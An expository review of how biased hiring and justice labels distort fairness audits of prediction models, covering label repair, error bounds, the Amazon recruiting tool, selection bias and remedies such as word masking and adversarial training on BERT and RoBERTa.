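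In the face-outlining experiment by Parikh and colleagues, testing on biased labels overstated the gap at one bias level and understated it at another. At a bias level of 50 per cent, the gap was 11.4 points on the biased labels and 5.5 on the correct ones. At 75 per cent, the figures were 10.0 and 17.0. An auditor with only the biased labels would have seen the gap shrink slightly between the two levels, although the true gap tripled.

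### The false-positive gap

Sariola and colleagues studied this problem using real hiring decisions from the age experiment, namely its callbacks. The experiment varied age at random across comparable résumés, so the callback rates should have been equal apart from chance. This makes it possible to estimate how many labels are wrong.

The researchers combined the middle-aged and oldest applicants into one "older" group. They trained a random forest and a small neural network to predict callbacks from details such as age group, gender, location and skills. To compare the models fairly, they counted the 16 per cent of test applicants with the highest predictions from each model as selected, because the employers' overall callback rate was 16 per cent.

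Their main measure of discrimination is the *false-positive gap*. A false positive is an applicant whom the model selects although the label is "no", and a group's false-positive rate is the share of its "no" labels for which this happens:

false-positive gap = rate for younger applicants − rate for older applicants

A positive gap indicates a penalty on older applicants, because among people who didn't deserve a callback, the model is more likely to select the younger ones; a negative gap indicates the reverse.

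The measure depends on the labels being right, as a small invented example in the paper demonstrates. Each group has 100 applicants labelled "no", of whom the model selects 30 younger and 20 older ones. Now suppose that 20 younger applicants got a callback only because of their age, and that 20 older applicants missed one because of theirs. Correcting these 40 labels changes both rates:

| Labels | Group | Labelled "no" | Selected by the model | False-positive rate |
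|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Younger | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Original | Older | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | Younger | 120 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Corrected | Older | 80 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The gap in false positive rates rises from 0.10 to 0.3125, although the model's decisions are the same. The example assumes that the model selected 15 of the 20 younger applicants, who become false positives, and 15 of the 20 older ones, who stop being false positives. If it had selected none of the 40, both rates would be 0.25 and there would be no gap. If it had selected all of them, the gap would be about 0.42. The gap therefore depends on which applicants have wrong labels as well as how many.

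### Choosing which labels to repair

Sariola and colleagues repair labels in pairs. They change one younger applicant's "yes" to "no" and one older applicant's "no" to "yes", and repeat this until both groups have the same callback rate. With the published counts, this takes about 410 changes in each group, or 2 per cent of all the labels.

This is far fewer than the earlier estimate of roughly 1,190 flipped labels, which assumed that the younger applicants' callback rate was fair. The repair keeps the total number of callbacks fixed, so the fair rate it uses lies between the two groups' rates. Random assignment implies that the two groups should have the same callback rate, but it doesn't determine what that rate should be.

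To choose the labels, the researchers estimate how much age mattered for each applicant. They train a random forest on the callbacks and ask it for two predictions per applicant, one with the age group set to "younger" and one with it set to "older", leaving everything else unchanged. Statisticians call this method *virtual twins*. The difference is an estimate of the *individual treatment effect*:

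τ̂(x) = predicted chance if younger − predicted chance if older

An applicant with predictions of 0.25 and 0.15, for example, has an estimated effect of 0.10.

The algorithm removes callbacks from the younger applicants with the largest effects, who apparently gained most from their age. As printed, it adds callbacks for the older applicants with the *smallest* effects. This conflicts with the text, where the procedure changes the labels that discrimination most likely influenced. Since τ̂ is the gain from being younger, an older applicant whom age harmed badly would have a large effect. The longer version that Sariola and colleagues posted in July 2025 contains the same line, so it is unclear from the two papers whether the line is a misprint or the rule used in the experiments.

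The choice of rule could affect the results. Older applicants with large effects tend to have low predictions at their actual age, so the model will probably reject them. Changing their labels to "yes" reduces the number of older people labelled "no" but not the number of false positives, so the older group's false positive rate rises and the gap narrows. The printed rule tends to pick older applicants with higher predictions, whom the model is more likely to select. Correcting their labels widens the gap.

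### Results on the age experiment

The researchers compared their repair with a common treatment, which equalises the two groups' callback rates by deleting randomly chosen older applicants without a callback from the training set. In the full dataset, this would mean deleting about 6,300 of the 21,945 rejections. The treatment corrects no labels, so an older applicant who was wrongly rejected is either deleted or keeps the wrong label.

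| Training data | Test labels | False-positive gap, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Original | 0.038 |
| Equalised callback rates | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised callback rates | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 0.017 |

On the original test labels, equalising the rates seemed to remove the penalty on older applicants and even give them a small advantage. On the repaired labels, it seemed to leave a penalty. Sariola and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness". Repairing the training labels as well reduced the gap from 0.042 to 0.017 (60 per cent) and lowered the AUC by about one percentage point.

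For the neural network, the gap after equalising was 0.095 on the repaired labels, which the paper's abstract gives as a disparity of about 10 per cent. The researchers do not report the untreated model's gap on the repaired labels, so we can't tell from the experiment whether equalising the rates helped. Comparing 0.042 with 0.038 would mix two sets of test labels.

Another run randomly removed older applicants with callbacks until callback rates differed by 10 percentage points, about twice the original difference. The equalised forest's gap was −0.038 on the original labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones. With repaired training labels, the gap was 0.049, but the AUC fell by about 2.1 percentage points.

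The last run imitated ordinary hiring records, in which age often goes together with something employers value. In the original experiment, listing Spanish improved an applicant's chances and was unrelated to age. The researchers created new samples by dropping selected applicants. In the most extreme sample, 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones listed Spanish. The equalised forest then had a gap of about −0.08 on the original labels and 0.145 on the repaired ones. For the neural network, the gaps were −0.11 and 0.27. By the paper's definition, a negative gap is a penalty on younger applicants and a positive gap is a penalty on older ones, though a sentence in its results section reverses the two by mistake.

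This run is hard to interpret as evidence of discrimination. If younger applicants more often have a useful skill, such as speaking Spanish, a fair employer may call back more of them, but the repair as described makes the callback rates equal anyway. Part of the 0.27 may therefore be a reward for speaking Spanish. Sariola (2025), in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, describes a related test in which one group was better qualified. Popular treatments that equalise outcomes then created discrimination, and a repair that equalises callback rates could do the same.

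### How reliable are the repaired labels?

The models predicted callbacks poorly. The untreated forest had an AUC of 0.576 and the neural network 0.59, while random guessing would give 0.5. The forest's accuracy was 77.6 per cent, but always predicting "no callback" would be right 84 per cent of the time. This is partly because the age experiment used deliberately similar résumés, and callbacks probably depend heavily on factors specific to the employer.

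Weak prediction matters for the repair because a random forest also estimates the individual effects. Random assignment provides good evidence of how many labels are wrong, but if the forest can barely predict who got a callback, it can't reliably identify the people who lost one because of their age.

The virtual twins may also be imperfect. According to the longer version of the paper, the inputs include a résumé type, with codes for young, middle and old. If a twin's age group is changed but its résumé type is not, the résumé type still hints at the original age, so the estimate may miss part of the effect.

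Another problem is that the same method repairs both the training labels and the test labels. A model trained on the repaired labels learns to favour the same kinds of applicant as the method does, so it scores better when tested against labels repaired the same way. The improvement from 0.042 to 0.017 may be partly due to this agreement.

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) measured a similar effect in a network that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, its outlines scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against those of another network trained on some of the same expert labels. The two networks shared errors, so their agreement overstated the accuracy of both. The choice of reference also changed the fairness results. None of 63 statistical tests showed a significant difference between groups when the reference was the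 experts' outlines, but 11 did when it was the other network's, all of them for age. The age gap had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6, but scores within each group varied only a quarter as much, so even the smaller gap was significant. For the age experiment, repairing the test labels by an unrelated method would be a stronger check.

Audit data also allow a simpler measurement that needs no repaired labels. The age groups are equally qualified by design, so a model without a penalty should select about the same share of each. Sariola and colleagues mainly report the false-positive gap and do not include this comparison. But more than 80 per cent of each group has the label "no", and a model this weak selects people labelled "yes" only slightly more often than people labelled "no". A false-positive gap of −0.031 on the original labels therefore suggests that the equalised forest selected older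 applicants somewhat more often than younger ones. Repairing the test labels can't change whom it selected, so by this measure the forest may have had no overall penalty against older applicants, even though its false-positive gap on the repaired labels was positive.

The published response so far does not settle these doubts. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screeners, summarises Sariola and colleagues' result as a warning about fairness measures, and adds that a tool can also appear neutral because it is bad at judging candidates. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the applicants' true quality, that they used only one dataset, and that the repair may introduce new biases depending on which labels it changes.

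### Bounds on the distortion

If nobody knows which labels are wrong, an auditor can still calculate the best and worst cases. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived such bounds for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The data record arrests rather than offences, so people who reoffend without being caught have the wrong label.

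Suppose that a group has N people labelled "no", that the model selects F of them, and that h of the N should have been labelled "yes". If there are no errors in the other direction and h is no larger than F, then

(F − h)/(N − h) ≤ true false-positive rate ≤ F/(N − h)

The lower bound applies if the model selected all h mislabelled people, and the upper bound if it selected none. For the older group in the example with 40 corrected labels, N is 100 and both F and h are 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. The corrected figure of 0.0625 falls within that range.

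By the same reasoning, the published effect in the age experiment is larger than the label changes allow. Equalizing the callback rates takes about 408 label changes per group. Even if the model had selected everyone whose label changed, the younger group's false-positive rate could rise by at most 408/11,304, or 0.036, and the older group's could fall by at most 408/21,945, or 0.019. The gap could therefore rise by at most 0.055, but the reported rise is 0.073, from −0.031 to 0.042. In the run with doubled discrimination, the ceiling is about 0.11 and the reported rise is 0.171.

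These ceilings assume that the two figures in each comparison come from the same predictions and that the repair stops once the rates are equal, as the paper describes. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The models may have differed between the two evaluations, or the code may have changed more labels than necessary. The first ceiling still allows a change of sign, but not a change as large as the published one.

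Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts. For simplicity, they assumed that the records of Black defendants were correct and that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. Among white defendants, the score had an AUC of about 0.69 for predicting rearrest. If 5 per cent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the AUC for actual reoffending could range from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12 per cent, which would make the two races' reoffending rates equal, it could range from 0.51 to 0.84. At that level, most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders would make the racial differences in error rates larger than those in the arrest data.

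The bounds are wide because they allow for extreme cases, such as every hidden reoffender having a low score. But they can also show how little bias it would take to overturn a finding. COMPAS appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, but 20 hidden reoffenders would make it fail the test if they all scored 8 out of 10. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be needed to make it fail.

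In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a risk score's apparent miscalibration by race could disappear if 6.9 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. An employer could do a similar calculation for a hiring model, using audit studies of comparable jobs to choose a plausible number of wrong labels.

Later work has extended this approach. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024) consider biased labels together with other faults in the data, such as bias in how people were selected for it. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derive bounds on how a decision would have changed if the person had belonged to another group, which is a different question. These bounds can help when an auditor can't run an experiment, but they don't correct the labels.

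### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Developers often find that a model becomes less accurate when they make it treat groups more equally. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that this cost can come from biased test labels. If two groups contain the same share of people who deserve a "yes", and a model says "yes" to one group more often, it must be making mistakes about at least one of them. Correcting those mistakes would improve both fairness and accuracy, but only the true labels would show the improvement in accuracy. (Fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, since selecting people by lottery is fair too.)

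To test this, Wick and colleagues needed data with known true labels. They generated some and also used the COMPAS data, which they sampled so that both groups had the same rate of reoffending. They treated the recorded reoffending as true and then added label bias. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when tested on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested on the unbiased labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

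The result depends on the groups really having equal rates. When the researchers used COMPAS data without equalising the rates first, making a model fairer at first reduced its accuracy even on the unbiased labels, and improved it only once the added label bias was large enough. NeurIPS's *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the published decision on the paper, records the reviewers' strong enthusiasm for its ideas but dissatisfaction with its experiments.

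*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) re-examined these experiments and separated label bias from selection bias, where the sample misrepresents a group. They found that reweighting the training examples addressed selection bias but not label bias. This supports Sariola and colleagues' argument against deleting rejected applicants, because deletion also changes the mix of examples and leaves wrong labels in place.

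Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, went beyond simulated bias by using a dataset that pairs people's guesses about how 856 school students would do with the students' actual results. They trained models on the guesses and tested them on the actual results. They used this design to challenge the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy, because copying biased guesses improves a model's measured accuracy less when it is tested on actual results. The dataset is small, and they acknowledge that the actual results probably still contain some bias.

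If the groups deserve callbacks at equal rates, a fairer model's lower accuracy in predicting past callbacks is weak evidence that it is worse at judging applicants, though it doesn't show that the model is better either.

### Finding better evidence without an audit study

Biased test labels don't affect the paired test, because the gap that Isley and colleagues measure depends only on the model's own scores. But the test doesn't show whether the model selects the best candidates.

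Measuring recall or accuracy requires better labels. Juni and colleagues recommend testing against expert labels and stating where the reference labels came from. For hiring, this could mean asking trained assessors to score a random sample of old applications with the group clues removed. The assessors may still share the original recruiters' ideas about merit, but even a few hundred new scores would show whether the old ones were systematically lower for one group at the same assessed quality.

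*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes on the test set, then automatically flags the labels of the most influential ones as suspect. But the test labels determine what counts as a mistake. If they contain the same penalty, a model that wrongly marks down an older applicant appears correct, and the method has no error to trace. It therefore works best with at least a small set of trustworthy test labels.

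Sariola plans to look for natural substitutes for an audit, starting with American bond decisions, in which a judge sets the amount a defendant must pay to be released before trial. Judges often have only one to three minutes per case, and some defendants later ask for a review. Sariola proposes to treat a changed amount as a sign that the first decision was unfair, and to compare these cases with those where the amount stayed the same. Unlike the ages in the hiring experiment, reviews are not assigned at random. Defendants with better lawyers may be more likely to ask for one, and the reviewing judge may share the first judge's bias.

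## Telling a learned penalty from other causes of a gap

If an audit finds that a model gives women lower scores than men, biased labels are only one possible explanation. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in the true outcome + gap in the labels' errors + gap in the model's errors

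Suppose a model's predictions average 0.60 for men and 0.52 for women. The 0.08 gap could come from recruiters who marked women down, a real difference in qualifications, a model that makes worse mistakes about women, or some mixture of these, and the auditor sees only the total. Better labels would remove a penalty and better data would reduce the model's errors, but neither would change a real difference.

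### Missing information

A real difference between groups can cause a gap in a paired test, even though both versions of a file contain the same qualifications. A model trained on fair labels can score the two versions differently if its inputs omit a feature that is relevant to the job and more common in one group.

Suppose admissions officers award one point for public service, which 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have done. The model's input omits public service but contains signals of gender. Its best prediction therefore includes 0.6 points for probable service if the file looks female and 0.4 if it looks male. Switching a file from female to male signals lowers the predicted score by 0.2 points, even though the officers ignored gender.

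The earlier formula for a linear model's paired gap multiplied the average shift in each number by that number's coefficient. Proposition 3 of Isley and colleagues shows where the coefficients come from when the model minimises squared error:

gap in the paired test = sᵀ · Var(R)⁻¹ · Cov(R, Y)

R is the list of numbers that represents a file, Y is the label, and s lists the average change in each number from the female to the male version of a file. Cov(R, Y) measures how each number varies with the label. Multiplying by Var(R)⁻¹ adjusts for correlations between the numbers and gives the model's coefficients. A number that reveals gender can get a nonzero coefficient because raters favoured one group or because it stands in for something that R leaves out, and the formula can't distinguish between these causes.

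In the example, R is a single number, 1 for male-looking files and 0 for female-looking ones, so s is 1. With equal numbers of men and women, R has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance with the label of −0.05. The gap is 1 × (1/0.25) × (−0.05), or −0.2.

A researcher can separate the two causes by adding the missing feature, who has done public service, to the model's inputs. Gender then no longer helps the model predict a fair label, and the gap disappears. If the officers also took points off for gender, that part of the gap remains. The model must still be able to detect gender, or the gap will disappear whatever its cause.

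Missing information may explain the gap of −0.64 ± 0.56 points, in women's favour, that Isley and colleagues found with the admissions officers' unaltered scores. They suggest that the text embedding missed features that were relevant to admission and correlated with gender. Models with a broader set of features, including details of past academic performance, had virtually no gap. This is weak evidence if the models used only the officers' 396 criteria, since the rewriting barely changes those. A model that combines the criteria with the text embedding is a better test because it can still detect gender. The researchers also trained such a model, and it best matches their description, "a broader collection of features".

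The officers' scores support the same explanation. Among applicants who were similar on the criteria, men scored 0.17 points higher than women (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Since the manipulation effect was 0.91, the officers would have had to mark men down by about 0.70 points to produce a gap of 0.64, but the interval allows for a penalty of at most 0.07. Missing information is therefore a much more likely cause than biased labels, although the gap has a wide margin of error and could be close to zero.

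In the public service example, the extra 0.2 points reflect work that women really did more often. A developer who mistook this gap for label bias and forced it to zero could do harm. Isley and colleagues found that one such correction unjustly penalised female applicants.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model has more than one possible explanation. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Men had submitted most of these résumés, which came from a ten-year period.

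By 2015, Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had identified, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

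The usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring decisions favoured men and the models copied them. Isley and colleagues suggest that the cause could instead be missing information. If the résumés recorded ability poorly, and some unrecorded skill was more common among male applicants than female ones, a model could use the word "women's" as a sign that the skill was absent. The low weight on programming skills is consistent with this, since it left the models with little direct evidence of ability.

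Dastin does not say what the models learned to predict, so there is also a third possibility. If they learned to predict whether Amazon had hired each applicant, the labels could have contained a penalty. But the team wanted to search the web for promising candidates, so the models may have measured only how closely someone resembled past applicants. Such a model would favour men because most applicants were men, even if Amazon had treated every application fairly.

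To decide between these explanations, an investigator would first need to know what the labels were, then have assessors score a sample of the old résumés without seeing signs of gender, and retrain the models on those scores. If the negative weight on "women's" disappeared, biased labels would be the likely cause. If it disappeared only after the models also received a better measure of ability, such as programming test results, missing information would be more likely. It would also help to know how many of the 500 models marked the word down. With so many terms and such erratic results, a few models could have done so by chance, but about as many others should then have rewarded it. The case is good evidence that a hiring model can penalise signs of gender, but Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems, so the cause remains unclear.

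### Too few examples of a group

A model may also be less accurate for a group because its training data includes few members of that group. Suppose a model's error for a group is 0.10 + 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. With 10,000 men and 100 women, the error is 0.11 for men and 0.20 for women. Adding 300 women reduces the women's error to 0.15 and more than halves the gap, without changing the labels.

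In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) test whether a gap in error between groups comes from having too few examples. They train a model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. If the gap closes as the samples grow, the group with the higher error had too few examples. If the curves level off at different heights, more examples won't close the gap. They then recommend using a more flexible model, in case the current one can't fit both groups, or adding variables, in case the existing ones predict one group's outcomes less well.

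Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the labels, and their test could miss a penalty that is also present in the test labels. An auditor could instead plot the gap in a paired test against the size of the training sample. A gap caused by scarce data should shrink as the sample grows, while a learned penalty should persist or even grow, because a model needs enough examples to learn the clues to group membership from noisy scores.

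Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of scarce data and biased labels. Besides flipping labels, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, again leaving the test data unaltered. They had eight tasks from seven datasets, because they used one dataset twice with different groups, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average difference between the two groups' true-positive rates. A group's true-positive rate is the share of its members whose correct answer is "yes" that the model also classifies as "yes". Zero means equal treatment by this measure, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change from training on the unaltered data. The first column of numbers gives the AUC for guessing the group from the other inputs.

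| Task and disadvantaged group | AUC for group | Unaltered data | Group left out | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local crime rates, non-white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
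| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |

Removing 80 per cent of the group's examples caused no significant change in any task. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in two tasks and narrowed it in one. Flipping only a fifth of the group's positive labels widened the gap significantly in four tasks, and for women in the income data it did as much harm as removing every woman. Even flipping every positive label made no significant difference in two tasks, which are those with the weakest clues to group membership. This agrees with the formula for the learned penalty, in which a weak clue spreads the deduction across both groups.

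The researchers then combined the two faults. In six of the eight tasks, with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the group out entirely gave a smaller gap than including it. They conclude that omitting a group may be better than training on biased labels for it. The evidence is mixed, because in seven tasks the difference was no larger than the typical variation between repetitions. The exception was unmarried people, for whom omission reduced the gap by 0.13. A safer conclusion is that adding people with biased labels brought no reliable benefit.

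Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. A model doesn't need examples of a group if the same rule works for everyone, for instance if education predicts income in the same way for men and women. A model trained without one group would fail on a disease whose symptoms differ between men and women.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect flipped labels when no correct ones are available. It measures how well a classifier separates "yes" cases from "no" cases within each group and across the groups. People who deserved a "yes" but got a "no" resemble the group's "yes" cases, so flipping makes the two kinds of case harder to separate. The measure rose when the researchers flipped labels and stayed fairly flat when they removed members of the group or added clues, although it hardly responded in the reoffending data. But some groups'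 outcomes are harder to predict even with correct labels. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

### When only selected people have outcomes

To avoid copying its recruiters' decisions, an employer can train a model on employees' job performance, but it has this data only for the people it hired. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that recruiters' prejudice against a group can then raise the model's scores for that group.

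Suppose that many men and women have identical files, and that in each group equal numbers would perform at 50, 60 and 70. The manager can tell them apart at interview, but the data don't record what the interview revealed. The manager hires men who would reach at least 60, but only women who would reach 70. The model's predictions depend on which label it learns:

| Label | Training data | Prediction for a man | Prediction for a woman |
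|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | People the manager hired | 65 | 70 |
| Whether the manager hired the person | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Performance, with zero for anyone not hired | All applicants | 43 | 23 |

The true average is 60 for both groups. Because the manager discriminated against women, only exceptional women were hired, so the model trained on the performance of those hired favours women. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". Models trained on the other two labels reproduce the manager's bias because they learn from the decision itself.

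Bias reversal happens only if the manager holds one group to a higher standard and uses relevant information that is missing from the data. The performance label must also be fair. If supervisors underrate women after hiring them, the model can still learn a penalty. When the model isn't given group membership and can only partly infer it, the effect can go in either direction. Reversal doesn't make the model accurate, since both predictions in the example are too high.

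Rambachan and Roth checked the mechanism with records of police searches in New York, where bias means searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and simulated different levels of bias by discarding some searches. As the bias increased, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict the decision to search placed more. The simulation confirms the theory when the theory's conditions hold, but doesn't measure how often those conditions hold.

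The conditions for reversal may not have held in the data from a large American company that Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used in *Hiring as Exploration*. They trained a model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and updated it with the outcomes of applicants the company had interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of the people the company's screeners chose to interview, but only 4.2 per cent of those the model chose. Reversal requires screeners to have useful information that the model lacks, and these screeners did not seem to have any. They had largely the same résumé information as the model, and the applicants whom strict screeners selected did no better than those whom lenient ones selected. This doesn't refute the theory, which compares models trained on the choices of more and less biased screeners. The label, whether an applicant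 was hired, was also a human decision, so it could contain a penalty from the people who made the job offers.

Li and colleagues built a second model that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that it could learn from the results. It raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3 per cent. Extra credit for uncertainty helps groups with few examples, so the higher share alone is weak evidence about the cause of the original gap. The hiring rates are better evidence. An estimated 27 per cent of this model's choices would have been hired, compared with 10 per cent of the screeners' choices and 32 per cent of the ordinary model's. This suggests that the ordinary model overlooked many promising applicants from groups with few examples in its data. The estimates assume that applicants with similar recorded details would have done equally well whether or not the company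 interviewed them.

An employer can also check whether its past selectors held a group to a higher standard. In the example with the prejudiced manager, women were hired less often than men but performed better once hired. Together, these facts suggest a higher standard for women, but neither is enough alone. A lower hiring rate may reflect fewer qualified applicants, and a higher success rate can occur under a single standard if more of the group's members are far above it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate this with a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71 per cent of the time and those from the other 64 per cent, although the bank applies the same standard to both.

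Gaebler and Goel prove that when a group is selected less often and its selected members do better, the group did face a higher standard, provided that the group's share of people steadily rises or steadily falls as quality increases. This condition can fail if selectors find one group easier to judge. In one of their examples, a bank uses the same standard for both groups, yet lends to 38 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other, and borrowers from the first group repay more often. They found the condition held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. For a hiring model, the test also requires a fair measure of how employees performed.

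### Unequal opportunities before anyone gives a score

Average scores can differ even if every rater treats applicants alike. Suppose that men and women are equally able, but 60 per cent of the men and only 40 per cent of the women have had an internship. If the scoring formula gives ten points for an internship, men average two points more. A paired test finds no gap, because both versions of a file list the same internships, and men and women with the same record get the same average score. A rater's penalty would show up in both comparisons. (The run in which Sariola and colleagues made Spanish more common among younger applicants raises the same difficulty.)

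Passing these tests doesn't prove the formula is fair. If women without internships do the job as well as men with them, the formula underrates those women. To detect this, researchers have to compare the scores of people who are equally good at the job or, for bail, equally risky.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, did this for defendants awaiting trial in New York City. For a linear risk score, the gap between equally risky Black and white defendants is

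Δ = Σₖ Γₖ·βₖ

Here βₖ is the weight on input k, and Γₖ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants who are equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. For example, if police and prosecutors have treated Black people more harshly, Black defendants will have more past convictions than equally risky white defendants. A score that counts convictions will then overstate Black defendants' risk.

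Courts learn how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. But New York assigns judges almost at random, and some release far more people than others. Arnold and colleagues used the results from the more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released nearly everyone. They found that a conventional score was 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher for Black defendants than for equally risky white ones. Subtracting the difference Γₖ from each input for Black defendants eliminated this gap. The new model, which also corrected for the missing outcomes, had a 12.1 per cent lower squared error. Unequal policing could still affect the measure of rearrest, as it could the arrest data that Fogliato and colleagues studied.

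These results are the strongest case for correcting a model, since the correction improved both fairness and accuracy. Rambachan and colleagues argue that an institution that wants a more equal result should keep the most accurate prediction and change its selection rule, for example by using a different cut-off for each group, rather than build a preference for equality into the prediction. Removing inputs or constraining the model can discard useful information, and a real difference in outcomes may need action well before people apply. They accept that this argument is weaker when nobody can define the outcome precisely, or when the company that controls the model doesn't share society's goals.

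Arnold and colleagues point out that their correction uses race explicitly, which could count as unlawful disparate treatment in the United States, but that a conventional score might also be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Isley and colleagues add that forcing equal results across groups can penalise a better-qualified group.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a missed opportunity changed what a person can do or only what their file contains. If a woman without an internship would do the job just as well, her low score is an error, and correcting it makes the prediction more accurate. If her lack of experience would make her slower in her first year, the score may be accurate for that year. Raising it, or lowering the cut-off for her, then means deciding that the employer should bear the cost of training her. One reason to do so is that if the employer rejects her, she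 doesn't gain the experience that the next employer will look for, and the first employer has no record of how she would have performed.

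## Ways to stop a model learning the penalty

A model trained on penalised scores deducts δ·q(x), the penalty in the labels multiplied by the probability that the file belongs to the penalised group. A developer can make q(x) less informative by removing group clues from the inputs, reduce δ by correcting or reweighting the labels, or leave both alone and restrict the decisions that the model may make. Collecting fairer labels would be the most direct remedy, but it is often expensive or impossible, and most experiments on hiring and admissions have changed the inputs instead.

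Those experiments also test whether a model penalises women by detecting them. If it does, the penalty should shrink as women become harder to detect, even when the labels are as biased as before.

### Hiding gender from the scoring model

In a 2025 study of language models, Peña and colleagues tried two ways of hiding gender. They trained a small network to score each applicant from the competencies in FairCVdb and an embedding of the applicant's biography. The embedding came from either BERT or RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pre-trained on more text, and they left both language models unchanged.

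The first remedy is to mask the words that most affect a biography's score. To find them, the researchers took a model already trained on penalised scores and applied *integrated gradients*. This technique starts with a blank text, changes it into the real biography in small steps, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word. They took the 20 most influential words in each biography, then listed the 30 most frequent of these for men and for women in each of four job sectors.

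Many of the listed words described the sector, as they should. Others indicated gender, some openly and some more subtly. In education, the women's lists included "husband", "children", "psychology" and "health", while the men's included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers replaced the gendered words and the applicants' names with a neutral placeholder, then retrained the model on the same penalised scores.

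The second remedy, *adversarial training*, leaves the text alone. During training, a separate classifier tries to guess the applicant's gender from the values in the scoring network's first layer, and the loss has an extra term:

loss = error in the score + λ · (information about gender in the first layer)

λ sets the weight of the extra term and was 0.1 in this study. The classifier's guesses show how much information about gender is left, and each training step changes the first layer to make gender harder to guess. SensitiveNets applied a similar idea to the face embeddings in FairCVtest before they reached the scoring model.

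| Language model and training | KL divergence | Men in the top 500 | Recall of the best men | Recall of the best women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, merit-only scores (control) | 0.008 | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| BERT, penalised scores | 0.310 | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| BERT, penalised scores, words masked | 0.027 | 50.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| BERT, penalised scores, adversarial | 0.042 | 54.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
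| RoBERTa, merit-only scores (control) | 0.012 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa, penalised scores | 0.339 | 67.0% | 83.6% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa, penalised scores, words masked | 0.017 | 49.0% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, penalised scores, adversarial | 0.049 | 54.6% | 83.4% | 76.6% |

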